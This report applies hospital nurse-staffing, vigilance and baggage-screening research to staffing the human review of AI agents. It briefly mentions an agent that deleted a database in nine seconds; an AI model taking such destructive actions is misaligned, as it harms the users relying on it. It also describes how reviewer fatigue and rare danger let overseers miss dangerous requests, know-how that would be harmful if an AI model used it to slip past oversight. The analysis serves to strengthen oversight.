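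The two studies agree less well than their matching figures suggest. In Pennsylvania the raw difference was 14 percent per patient, and it halved once the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and what kind of hospital treated them. In Europe there was almost no difference (0.5 percent, well within chance) until the researchers there made similar adjustments. Both adjustments could be right. Well-staffed European hospitals may take the sickest patients, which would hide the benefit of their nurses in the raw figures. But because the European result appears only after adjustment, it depends heavily on whether the researchers measured the right things.

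Hospitals that employ more nurses may also have better surgeons, newer equipment or more careful managers. Causation could also run the other way, if nurses leave hospitals where patients do badly. The Pennsylvania team accepted that their data couldn't rule this out. A review for NICE, the body that issues guidance to England's health service, found 35 studies by 2014. According to *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, almost all had the same weakness, because they compared different hospitals at one time. NICE concluded that year that it had too little evidence on how staffing and ward conditions relate to outcomes.

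### The same wards on different days

A better test compares the same ward on well-staffed and short-staffed days. Its managers, building and equipment change little from day to day, so they can't easily explain a difference in deaths.

*Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* (Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues, 2011) studied 43 units of one large American hospital. It counted a shift as understaffed if nursing hours fell at least eight short of what the hospital's software estimated was needed, which is equivalent to one nurse missing for a whole shift. About 16 percent of shifts were understaffed. In England, *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* (Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues, 2018) followed 32 wards of a single hospital trust for three years, and *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* (Saville, Jones and colleagues,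 2025) extended the method to four trusts over five years. In Japan, *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay* (Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2026) matched patients who had fewer nursing hours than was usual on their ward with similar patients who had more.

| Study | Size | What counted as short staffing | Difference in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needleman and colleagues | 197,961 admissions, one US hospital | A shift at least eight hours below target | 2% higher risk for each short shift |
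| Griffiths and colleagues | 138,133 patients, one English trust | A day below the ward's average | 3% higher risk for each short day |
| Saville and colleagues | 626,313 admissions, four English trusts | A day below the ward's average | 8% higher risk for each short day |
| Morioka and colleagues | 77,289 admissions, nine Japanese hospitals | Average hours over the stay below the ward's median | 3.1% died, against 2.8% of matched patients |

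These percentages apply to single shifts or days, so they add up. At 2 percent each, three short-staffed shifts raise a patient's risk by about 6 percent. In the hospital that Needleman and colleagues studied, about a third of patients stayed on units that had at least three such shifts during the patients' first 30 days.

That hospital's death rate was 61 percent of what national figures predicted for similar patients, and it usually met its staffing targets, so bad management is an unlikely explanation. A subtler problem is that the software could raise a shift's target during the shift. If several patients got worse, the unit would need more nurses and could fall below target because its patients were dying. Needleman and colleagues adjusted for the target itself, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all.

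Griffiths and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each day with the ward's own average. They found no link between staffing and how ill patients were on arrival. Adjusting for weekends, when other staff are also scarcer, made little difference. Shortages of doctors or therapists on weekdays could still account for part of the effect. Rubbo, Saville and colleagues warn in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England* (2023) that studies of a single profession may overestimate that profession's contribution for this reason.

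The within-ward studies make it likely that too few nurses cause some deaths, but how many is much less certain. Two English studies with nearly the same method estimated 3 percent and 8 percent a day, and some other estimates are too large to believe. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, on eight hospitals in Catalonia, reports a 59 percent lower risk of death for patients whose wards had more than 90 percent of the nursing hours they needed. However, sicker patients need more hours, which lowers this percentage even when staffing stays the same. Wieczorek‐Wojcik, Gaworska‐Krzemińska and colleagues (2020), in *In‐hospital mortality as the side effect of missed care*, estimated that one more hour of nursing per patient per day in a Polish hospital's medical wards would prevent 6.8 deaths per 1,000 patient days. Those wards had only 6.2 deaths per 1,000 patient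 days, and their records show none for the first nine months.

The Japanese study is the most relevant one for planning night shifts. Patients whose day shifts were short of nurses died more often than their matches (3.2% against 2.8%), but shortages in the evening and at night made no clear difference (3.1% against 3.0%). The study can't show whether nights need fewer staff, because the hospitals never ran their nights short enough for a fair test. Before matching, patients with short-staffed days had about 19% fewer daytime nursing hours than the others, while the gap at night was only about 10%.

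### California and Queensland

Some governments have set minimum ratios by law. California passed the first well-known law of this kind in 1999. In 2002 its governor announced a minimum of one licensed nurse for every six patients on medical and surgical wards, to be tightened later to one for every five. Hospital groups had wanted one for every ten.

The law's effect on patients is harder to determine. It covered hospitals across the whole state, leaving no similar group of Californian hospitals for comparison, so researchers looked to other states. *Non-exhaustive list of studies on the impact of nurse staffing levels* summarises a survey of 22,336 nurses in California, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, which led to an estimate that New Jersey would have 13.9 percent fewer patient deaths if its medical and surgical wards matched California's limits. This prediction is based on differences between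 hospitals, so it has all the weaknesses of the Pennsylvania study and doesn't show that deaths in California fell when the law took effect. The rule also counted licensed nurses, a wider group than registered nurses, so a hospital could meet the ratio partly with less-trained staff and get less benefit than the research on registered nurses suggests.

Queensland, in Australia, offers a much better test because its 2016 law applied to only 27 public hospitals. The law required their medical and surgical wards to average at least one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others in the state, before the law and two years after, using records of almost half a million patients.

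Before the law, nurses cared for between three and ten patients each, depending on the hospital. The average then fell by nearly one patient per nurse in the 27 hospitals and stayed the same elsewhere, according to QUT (2021), the Queensland university that took part in the study. The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11 percent in the 27 hospitals and rose by 7 percent in the comparison hospitals, though the rise could be chance. Readmissions within a week rose by 6 percent in the comparison hospitals and stayed level in the 27. Patients' stays got shorter everywhere, but by about 5 percent more where the ratios applied. McHugh and colleagues estimate that the law prevented 145 deaths in those hospitals, or about one for every 1,100 patients treated in the later period.

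Mortality changed by more than the added staffing can explain. The odds of death fell in the hospitals with ratios and rose in the others, which left them about 17 percent lower in the hospitals with ratios than if those hospitals had followed the others' trend. Yet McHugh and colleagues estimate that one fewer patient per nurse lowers the odds by 7 percent, and the average reduction was slightly less than one patient. More than half of the gap must therefore come from chance or from something else that changed in those hospitals. The government also chose the 27 hospitals rather than selecting them at random, and only about 30 percent of nurses answered the surveys that measured staffing. Even so, the 7 percent estimate matches those from Pennsylvania and Europe, and this time it comes from hospitals whose staffing changed.

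### Did the extra nurses pay for themselves?

McHugh and colleagues estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions in Queensland saved about A$70 million, more than twice the cost of the added nurses. The nurses therefore cost less than A$35 million, or at most about A$240,000 per death prevented, before counting any savings.

Nearly all the savings must have come from shorter stays, which freed 29,222 bed days. The study counted only 255 avoided readmissions, worth about A$5 million at an assumed A$20,000 each. A freed bed saves money only if the hospital closes it or uses it for a patient who would otherwise have needed an additional bed. A hospital with a long waiting list will use the bed, but its total spending may not fall.

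The English figures depend even more on shorter stays. Saville and colleagues calculated that bringing every understaffed day up to the ward's average would cost £197 per admission, about 5 percent of the cost of treating the patient. It would prevent 6,527 of 31,885 deaths if the whole association between understaffing and death is causal. The cost would then be £2,778 for each additional year of life in full health, and NICE regards anything below £10,000 as exceptional value. Fewer readmissions and less staff sick leave would offset only 3.4 percent of the extra wages, but shorter stays would save 2.7 times those wages, leaving a large net saving.

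That saving depends on a finding that patients in the English study stayed 69 percent longer if their ward was short of registered nurses on each of their first days. The Japanese patients with below-median staffing stayed only 6 percent longer than the patients they were matched with. The two studies define short staffing differently, but the gap between their results is large enough to make the English saving doubtful. Even without the saving, the extra nurses look like good value because the cost per year of life is low.

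### A slope or a threshold?

The data don't show a threshold between safe and dangerous staffing, although a legal minimum suggests one. In Pennsylvania, Aiken and colleagues found no sign that the harm from an extra patient varied with workload between four and eight patients per nurse. They had too few hospitals at ten patients per nurse to draw conclusions about that level. Griffiths and colleagues allowed for a nonlinear effect of nursing hours in their model, but the result was statistically indistinguishable from a straight line. Saville and colleagues found larger effects when they set the bar for adequate staffing above the ward's average, so the benefit of more registered nurses did not stop at the usual level.

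But an average over many wards can hide steep changes within each one. If one ward becomes overloaded at five patients per nurse and another at eight, the combined figures will show a gradual rise. A company that moved from 29 agents per reviewer to 35 would have its reviewers busy 88 percent of the time instead of about 71. Waits rise steeply at that level, so the few-percent rise in deaths per added patient across hospitals isn't a reliable guide to how much harm each added agent would bring.

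### What carries over to AI agents

The general finding probably carries over to people overseeing AI agents. A person who watches more cases notices less, even if she is trained, conscientious and aware that lives depend on her. *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021), a set of slides on the Queensland study, comes closest to showing this directly. Before the law, nearly one nurse in three said her ward had too few staff to detect early signs that a patient was getting worse. With one fewer patient per nurse, the odds that a nurse reported too little time to detect such changes were 13 percent lower. These are nurses' own judgements, and the deaths also reflect treatment and other care that nurses had no time to give.

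The number of patients or agents assigned to a person is a poor measure of workload. In the hospital Needleman and colleagues studied, a shift with unusually many admissions, transfers and discharges raised a patient's risk of death by 4 percent, twice as much as a shift that was a nurse short. A reviewer with 29 agents in steady work may likewise have a lighter workload than one with 15 agents that are all starting new tasks.

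Familiarity with the ward also seems to matter. Saville and colleagues used an earlier estimate that agency nurses, whom hospitals hire by the shift, save 62 percent fewer lives than permanent staff when they fill the same gaps. Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues studied three English hospitals in *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (2022). According to a summary by the Massachusetts Nurses Association, a nurses' union, they found that deaths were related to the number and seniority of registered nurses but not to agency staffing. A company that uses outside reviewers at night should therefore test whether they catch as many problems as its own staff before treating them as equivalent.

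Extra reviewers could also pay for themselves, but the hospital savings aren't evidence of whether they would. The example fleet makes 876,000 requests a year. Suppose one in 10,000 is dangerous and an additional post, at $520,000 a year, raises the catch rate by five percentage points. Reviewers would then refuse between four and five more dangerous requests a year, and the post would break even if each would have caused about $120,000 of damage. Agents that can delete a customer database could easily cause that much damage, but agents that sort documents probably couldn't. The danger rate and the five-point increase are assumptions, and a company would have to measure both for its own agents.

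Nurse-to-patient ratios can't be applied to agent oversight. On the wards that Griffiths and colleagues followed, each patient received 4.75 hours of registered nurses' time a day, while each agent in the example fleet takes 36 minutes of a reviewer's time. Nurses spend much of their time on medicines, dressings and other physical care, so these studies don't show how many patients a nurse could look after if she only had to watch them. It would therefore be meaningless to apply the 7 percent increase per patient to the step from four patients to 29 agents, which would multiply the odds of harm by more than five.

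Agents can also cause harm more quickly. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds, whereas patients often get worse over hours, and a nurse who arrives late may still save them. Queensland's law allows more patients per nurse at night, which makes sense if most of them are asleep, but the example fleet makes as many requests at 4 a.m. as at noon. Unlike a hospital ward, though, a company that runs short of reviewers can reduce the workload by pausing some of its agents.

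In England, Saville and colleagues found that providing extra staff only for the sickest patients cost £9,848 per year of healthy life, three and a half times as much as providing them for everyone. They suggest that the sickest patients may have less to gain because some will die whatever the nurses do. This result would probably mislead a company that applied it to AI oversight, because a reviewer can prevent all the harm from a dangerous request by refusing it, while reviewing a harmless request prevents none. Extra reviewing time should therefore go first to the requests that could do the most damage.

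## What do nurses leave undone when there are too few of them?

A nurse with too many patients has to choose which tasks to skip. Researchers call the result missed care, meaning nursing care that a patient needed but got too late, only in part, or not at all. Missed care may help explain why patients on short-staffed wards die more often, and it suggests what an overloaded overseer of AI agents would skip. *The impact of “missed nursing care” or “care not done” on adults* (Willis and Brady, 2021) classes it as an error of omission, unlike giving the wrong drug, which is an error of commission.

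Omissions are hard to count because hospitals mostly record what nurses did, so researchers ask the nurses. Griffiths, Recio-Saucedo and colleagues found 18 studies that compared missed care with staffing, all of which relied on surveys of nurses or patients (*The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care*, 2018). The main European questionnaire lists 13 activities and asks nurses which ones were necessary on their last shift but left undone for lack of time. Across 12 countries, 88 percent of nurses reported leaving at least one undone.

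Nurses' answers depend on memory and on what each nurse considers necessary, and nurses can't report warning signs they never noticed. The same nurses usually report how many patients they had, so a nurse who is unhappy at work might overstate both her patient load and the care left undone. Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs*, call this common-method bias.

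*Evaluating the effects of supplementing ward nurses on quality of newborn care*, the protocol for a Kenyan project, describes a planned measure that is more direct. Researchers would score each baby's care by comparing the items of care it received with those it should have received, then check whether scores improve when hospitals add nurses. Every item counts equally, so the score still doesn't distinguish trivial omissions from dangerous ones.

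### The tasks that go first

In the five studies that used the 13-item list, nurses most often skipped comforting and talking with patients, followed by educating patients and families, and then documenting care. They least often skipped treatments and procedures, skin care and pain management. Across the questionnaires, they missed planning and communication more often than clinical care. *Nursing Practice Environments and Professional and Care-Related Outcomes in Portuguese Emergency Services* reports much the same pattern in 2018 and 2022, when only about 6 percent of nurses could deliver all the care their patients needed.

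Watching patients ranks in the lower half of the 13-item list, but 27 percent of nurses in the European survey said they had missed some necessary surveillance on their last shift.

Recio-Saucedo, Dall'Ora and colleagues (2017) suggest in *What impact does nursing care left undone have on patient outcomes?* that nurses decide what to skip partly by how long a task takes and how soon skipping it would affect the patient. Willis and Brady add that nurses are less likely to miss care that a doctor has ordered. Probably nobody will notice that day if a nurse skips a ten-minute talk with a patient, but a missed dose leaves a gap on the chart, and a patient in pain will ask again.

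A Swiss survey in Griffiths and colleagues' review fits this explanation. Of 32 tasks, monitoring patients in ways that nurses themselves felt were necessary was the 11th most often missed, while monitoring that a doctor had prescribed was 19th. The work is nearly the same, but someone else expects the prescribed monitoring to be done. This is one survey, so the difference is only suggestive.

Nurses may be right to skip conversation first if they would otherwise skip giving medicine, and Griffiths and colleagues doubt that missed conversation directly explains deaths. But small omissions can add up to what Willis and Brady call "failure to maintain", in which a series of minor lapses leaves a frail patient with a complication such as pneumonia. Poor mouth care may contribute to pneumonia, though the evidence for particular lapses is inconsistent. One Californian study linked raising the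 head of the bed to 26 percent less hospital-acquired pneumonia but found no link with mouth care.

### How much of it is due to staffing?

Fourteen of the 18 studies found significantly more missed care where there were fewer nurses. In England, nurses with about six patients or fewer had 66 percent lower odds of leaving something undone than nurses with about 12 or more. Griffiths and colleagues point out that the share of nurses who left something undone fell only from 89 to 75 percent, and they conclude that low staffing doesn't cause most missed care. Adding support workers mostly made no difference to the amount of missed care.

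Tiredness seems to explain little of the rest, based on the one estimate here. In *Association Between Missed Nursing Care and Nurse Fatigue*, a survey of 183 nurses in Saudi Arabia, those who recovered poorly between shifts reported more missed care, but the correlation was only 0.12, so recovery would account for between 1 and 2 percent of the variation.

### Does missed care explain the deaths?

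Ball, Bruyneel and colleagues, in *Post-operative mortality, missed care and nurse staffing in nine countries*, combined the patient data from the European study by Aiken and colleagues with the nurses' answers about missed care. On average, nurses left 25.6 percent of the 13 activities undone, or just over three. For each increase of ten percentage points in missed care, the odds of a patient dying within 30 days were 16 percent higher.

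Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 6.8 percent higher odds of death, or 5.6 percent once the analysis accounted for missed care. That drop of about a sixth suggests that missed care explains only part of the link between staffing and death. In a second model, which estimated the effect of staffing on missed care together with the effect of missed care on death, missed care accounted for about 28 percent of the staffing effect.

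Ball and colleagues conclude that missed care is a link between staffing and death. In the second model, the remaining effect of staffing was more than twice as large as the part that ran through missed care. The remaining effect was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule it out, so the result doesn't show that missed care explains the whole effect. Missed care could explain more than a quarter of it, though, because a 13-item questionnaire is a crude measure.

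The Swiss evidence is weaker than it first looks, because one or two unusual hospitals could have produced the result for reasons unrelated to nursing. In *Associations between rationing of nursing care and inpatient mortality in Swiss hospitals*, Schubert, Clarke and colleagues compared eight hospitals, where they had surveyed nurses, with 71 similar ones. Patients had 51 percent higher odds of dying where nurses reported the most missed care, but that group was a single hospital. Before adjustment for how ill the patients were, the excess was 59 percent. This unadjusted figure fell to 33 percent when the researchers added the next-worst hospital to the group, and to between 5 and 7 percent when they added one or two more.

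Two other studies found no link between missed care and death. Recio-Saucedo and colleagues describe one of 12 Italian medical units, where patients who died had missed about as much care as those who survived. The other, by Lucero and colleagues, matters more because it covered the same hospitals and patients as Aiken and colleagues' Pennsylvania study, which did link deaths to nurses' workloads. Lucero and colleagues found that the care nurses said they had missed was unrelated to deaths. Either short staffing harmed patients in some other way, or the nurses' answers, which covered only seven tasks, didn't capture the omissions that mattered.

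### Late checks and slow responses

Electronic records don't depend on nurses' memories. Redfern and colleagues analysed 2.9 million sets of vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, from 32 wards of an English hospital. After each check, a protocol set the interval until the next, from 12 hours for stable patients to an hour or less for the sickest. A check counted as missed if it was overdue by more than 67 percent of that interval. Nurses missed 17 percent of all checks and 44 percent of those for the sickest patients.

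The contrast is partly due to the rule for counting a check as missed. A check due in one hour counted as missed after 100 minutes, but one due in 12 hours counted as missed only after 20 hours. Nurses also had good reasons for some delays, such as letting a patient sleep.

One more hour of registered nursing per patient per day, about a fifth more than these wards had, would cut missed checks among the sickest patients by less than one percentage point. Having more nursing assistants reduced missed checks overall but made no difference for the sickest patients.

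Griffiths, Ball and colleagues (2018), in *Nurse staffing levels, missed vital signs and mortality in hospitals*, compared missed vital-sign checks with deaths. For each day on which nurses missed an above-average share of a very ill patient's checks, the patient's risk of death was 34 percent higher. Some of that increase may arise because the sickest patients' checks have tight deadlines, which are easier to miss, although the analysis adjusted for how ill patients were.

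Whether missed checks explained the effect of staffing on deaths depended on how the researchers measured staffing. When they counted days with fewer registered nurses than usual, each such day was associated with a 3 percent higher risk of death, which fell to 1 percent after they accounted for missed checks. When they instead measured nursing hours above or below the average, accounting for missed checks made no difference. They call the evidence ambiguous and advise against using the rate of missed checks to set staffing.

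A check protects a patient only if somebody acts on the result. Death after a complication, known as failure to rescue, can follow from a missed sign, a message nobody passed on or a slow response. Ball and colleagues cite research in which hospitals with high and low death rates had very similar rates of complications after surgery but differed in how many patients died once they had a complication.

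*The association between nurse staffing levels and a failure to respond*, by Smith, Redfern and colleagues, examined 114,504 readings from the same English hospital, all so abnormal that a doctor should have come within 30 minutes. The records didn't include doctors' visits, so the researchers checked whether, within four hours, the patient had a better reading, moved to intensive care or was given a decision for end-of-life care. One of these happened in only half the cases. Some of the other patients had presumably received prompt treatment that hadn't worked yet, so this doesn't mean that staff failed half the time. Each additional hour of registered nursing per patient per day was associated with about 2 percent fewer cases with none of these results, while additional assistants had no clear effect.

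### What overseers of agents may drop

There appears to be no comparable study of people who oversee AI agents, so this paragraph and the tasks below are inferred from nursing. The request queue resembles a doctor's orders because each request has a time on it, an agent may be waiting for the answer, and a manager can see the backlog. Other parts of the job lack these prompts, so a team under pressure may keep the queue short but drop the tasks below. A near miss here is a dangerous action that a reviewer stopped at the last moment or that did no harm only by luck.

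| Task an overseer may drop | Similar nursing task | What a company could log |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the context of a request, such as what is on a storage volume | Assessing a newly admitted patient | Which records the reviewer opened before deciding, and for how long |
| Checking that an approved action did what the agent described | Checking whether a medicine worked | The share of approved actions that somebody checked, and how soon |
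| Looking at agents that haven't asked for anything | Monitoring patients beyond what a doctor ordered | The time since a person last looked at each agent |
| Writing handover notes | Documenting care | Whether each shift left a note, and which open problems it left out |
| Reporting near misses | No close match | Near-miss reports compared with the number of dangerous requests refused |
| Correcting an agent's instructions or permissions | Updating a care plan | Identical requests that keep returning after the same answer |

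Waiting times can improve when reviewers skip these tasks. Suppose that reading context takes two of the three minutes per decision in the example fleet, and reviewers start skipping it for half the requests. The average review then takes two minutes. By the Erlang C formula, with five reviewers about a third of requests would wait, and the average wait across all requests would be 0.4 minutes. Seven reviewers who read everything would achieve much the same results. A manager who saw only waiting times might cut two posts and report a saving of about a million dollars a year.

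The fleet's workload also includes only decisions. Each hour, seven reviewers have about two hours of spare time in total. If checking an approved action afterwards took one minute, 100 checks would use 100 minutes of that, leaving about three minutes per person for handover notes, near-miss reports and everything else. These checks can usually wait for a quiet moment, so they don't need many extra staff, but in a busy hour they would be the easiest thing to skip. A company that wants them done should include them in the workload when deciding how many reviewers to hire.

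A company could notice a decline in review quality sooner by logging skipped tasks than by tracking its catch rate. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the fleet makes about seven dangerous requests a month, too few to show a gradual decline, whereas reviewers skip or complete these tasks on every shift. The most informative comparison is probably between busy and quiet hours for the same team. If reviewers open the context of 60 percent of requests when the queue is empty and 20 percent when ten are waiting, workload is a likely cause of the difference.

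These logs would make poor performance targets. Nurses sometimes skip a check because they judge it unnecessary, and a reviewer may likewise be right to approve a familiar request without opening anything. Reviewers paid by the number of records they open could also open them without reading. A company should use the logs to look for changes over time, and test whether reviewers who skip more context also miss more of the dangerous requests it plants among the real ones.

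A company could also copy the nurses' questionnaire and ask reviewers at the end of a shift which tasks they had no time for. This takes a minute and covers things that logs don't record, such as a doubt the reviewer had no time to follow up. The answers should be anonymous, because a reviewer who fears for her job has a reason not to report skipped tasks.

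## How do fatigue and rare danger affect a reviewer?

Reviewers can approve dangerous requests even when they have enough time to review every request. The most direct evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

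Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

The testers would also have added little as a second check on the automated reviewer. It allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6 percent of the commands.

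The testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone protecting her own company's database may read more carefully. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic sells the automated reviewer that did better, and published the results to explain why it was making that reviewer the default.

Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the experiment can't show whether one tester in seven read every prompt or every tester read about one prompt in seven. An employer would choose reviewers more carefully in the first case and change the work in the second. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts, which makes it harder to tell whether those who refused the dangerous one recognised it or were simply quick to refuse.

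The fall from 17 to 5 percent has several possible causes. A tester who has answered 50 prompts may be tired, or may have learned to expect nothing dangerous after seeing 50 harmless prompts in a row. A break might help with tiredness, but it won't necessarily change that expectation. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have been hastier people to begin with.

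With seven reviewers on duty, each handles about 14 requests an hour from the example fleet and reaches her 50th after three and a half hours. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, as assumed earlier, the fleet makes about 88 dangerous requests a year. At the testers' catch rate, reviewers would refuse 12 of them and approve 76. Trained reviewers who spend three minutes on each decision should do better, but nobody has measured by how much.

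### Time on watch

The psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of keeping watch in 1948. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and reported its rare double steps. They began to miss more of these after 10 to 15 minutes, and their detection rate levelled off after half an hour. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review of ways to counter it, cites a fall of 15 percent in 30 minutes on a monotonous task.

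*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a memo telling reviewers to concentrate is unlikely to help much.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. A person may become worse at telling signals from noise, or may become more reluctant to report a signal she is unsure about. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of measures, sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

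d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

For a reviewer, H is the share of dangerous requests she refuses and F is the share of harmless ones she refuses. The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z is 0 for 50 percent, 1 for 84 percent and −1 for 16 percent. Suppose a reviewer starts her shift by refusing 84 percent of dangerous requests and 16 percent of harmless ones. Her d′ is 2 and her c is 0. If she later refuses 50 percent of the dangerous requests and 2 percent of the harmless ones, d′ is still about 2 but c has risen to about 1. She can tell the two apart as well as before, but needs stronger evidence before she refuses. If she instead refuses 50 percent of the dangerous requests and still refuses 16 percent of the harmless ones, d′ has halved and she has become worse at recognising danger.

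See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, fell in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues replied that much of this decline might not be real. People in these experiments raise very few false alarms, and a rate already near zero can't fall much further, so a growing reluctance to report signals looks like a loss of sensitivity. More recent analyses point to lapses, moments when the person isn't attending at all. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once and urge caution in applying laboratory results to work that the experiments don't resemble.

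A brief lapse of attention matters less when reviewing requests than it does in the clock test. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, point out that the signal in a classic vigilance experiment lasts between 0.002 and 1.5 seconds, and whoever looks away misses it for good. A bag in an X-ray machine stays on the screen until the screener moves the belt, so a moment's inattention needn't cause an error. A request also waits for a decision, but watching an agent as it works is more like the clock test. The vigilance decrement is therefore a stronger reason to limit continuous live monitoring than continuous reviewing.

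### Twenty minutes at the X-ray machine

Airports limit how long a person may look at X-ray images. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2016), cabin baggage screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do something else for at least 10 minutes. American screeners worked 30-minute turns in 2015, according to Speed and colleagues.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that the European limit doesn't come from research on X-ray screening and probably derives from vigilance experiments like Mackworth's. They tested the limit for four months at an international airport, where 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time and 19 others kept to about 20. The airport's software inserted images of fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images of real bags,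 so the researchers knew which ones each screener missed.

Screeners with the longer limit detected 85.5 percent of the planted threats, and those with the shorter limit detected 85.7 percent. Detection stayed level throughout the longer sessions when images came at a low or average rate, but when they came quickly, screeners sped up as the session went on and missed more threats. An earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern. Above 5.4 images a minute, the share of threats that screeners missed rose from 6 percent to 8 percent after 20 minutes and 13 percent after 30.

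The longer sessions averaged only 35 minutes, partly because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, so the results are little evidence about a compulsory hour. Planted threats were also fairly common, appearing in about one image in 45, and the software told screeners at once whether they had found them. A reviewer who waits weeks for a dangerous request, and never learns that she missed one, may lose concentration sooner.

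Differences between individual screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the explained variation in detection as session length, workload, date and time of day combined. An employer may gain more by finding out which reviewers catch the most, and why, than by shortening everyone's sessions.

Adopting the European limit would add little to the example fleet's costs. Screeners under that limit get 20 minutes an hour away from images, and each of the seven reviewers already has about 17 minutes an hour without a request, though scattered across the hour. Software could combine these gaps into longer breaks by sending new requests to colleagues. A reviewer could use some of the breaks for follow-up checks on approved actions, since the airport rule requires only a change of task. With six reviewers on duty, each would have only ten free minutes an hour, half of what the rule requires.

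### When danger is rare

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to search. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one and 30 percent when one in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

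Training doesn't stop reviewers from missing more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 breast radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that only about 1 percent of all the scans the radiologists read were positive. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, which they knew was a study, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight.

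Evans and colleagues couldn't vary rarity alone, because radiologists would notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer. False alarms were 27 percent in the laboratory and 20 percent in the clinic. By the formulas above, the criterion rose from −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in the clinic, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, but d′ also fell, from 1.8 to 1.4. If greater reluctance alone had caused the extra misses, false alarms should have dropped to about 10 percent. Some of those misses may therefore come from other differences between a working clinic and a quiet laboratory, although 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure.

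Reluctance does seem to be the main cause across many experiments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but rarity had no reliable effect on their ability to recognise one. Professionals and novices didn't differ reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true figure is probably below 1.8.

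This helps employers, because a reviewer who can still recognise a dangerous request doesn't need retraining to recognise one. It also suggests why reviewers find it hard to notice their own approval fatigue. A reviewer who expects harmless requests is right almost every time, and each harmless approval strengthens that expectation.

In most of the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues analysed, targets appeared in 2 to 5 percent of displays, and dangerous requests are probably far rarer. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players screen luggage, and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. With each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared, the detection rate fell by roughly the same number of percentage points. Game players have little at stake, but few laboratories could run enough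 trials to study such rare items.

Reviewers miss some dangers because they respond too quickly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who keep giving the same answer start to give it too soon. Searchers caught such mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last response. A reviewer who clicks Approve hundreds of times a week could benefit from a few seconds to take the click back before the agent acts. This costs almost nothing, but it helps only if she saw the danger and clicked too soon.

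### False alarms

An employer might use software to flag risky requests so that dangerous ones make up more of what the reviewer sees. If nearly all the flags are wrong, danger will still be rare among the flagged requests. Hospital staff use the term "alarm fatigue" for a similar problem, in which monitors sound so often when no action is needed that people respond slowly or stop responding. Analysts in security operations centres have the same problem with alerts.

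If software flagged 2 percent of the example fleet's requests, including 90 percent of the dangerous ones, reviewers would see 48 flags a day, and about one in 220 would be real. Dangerous requests would then be much more common than the one in 10,000 among all requests, but still rarer than the targets in most of the laboratory experiments. For one flag in ten to be real, the software would have to catch the same 90 percent while raising only about two flags a day.

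Reviewers would probably adjust to how often they encounter real danger. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that supports the idea that people on watch expect too many signals at first, then report fewer until their reports roughly match how often signals occur. A reviewer may therefore take flags seriously in her first week and, without deciding to, dismiss most of them by the second month. A trial covering only her first few days would overstate how well the flags work.

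### Nights and long shifts

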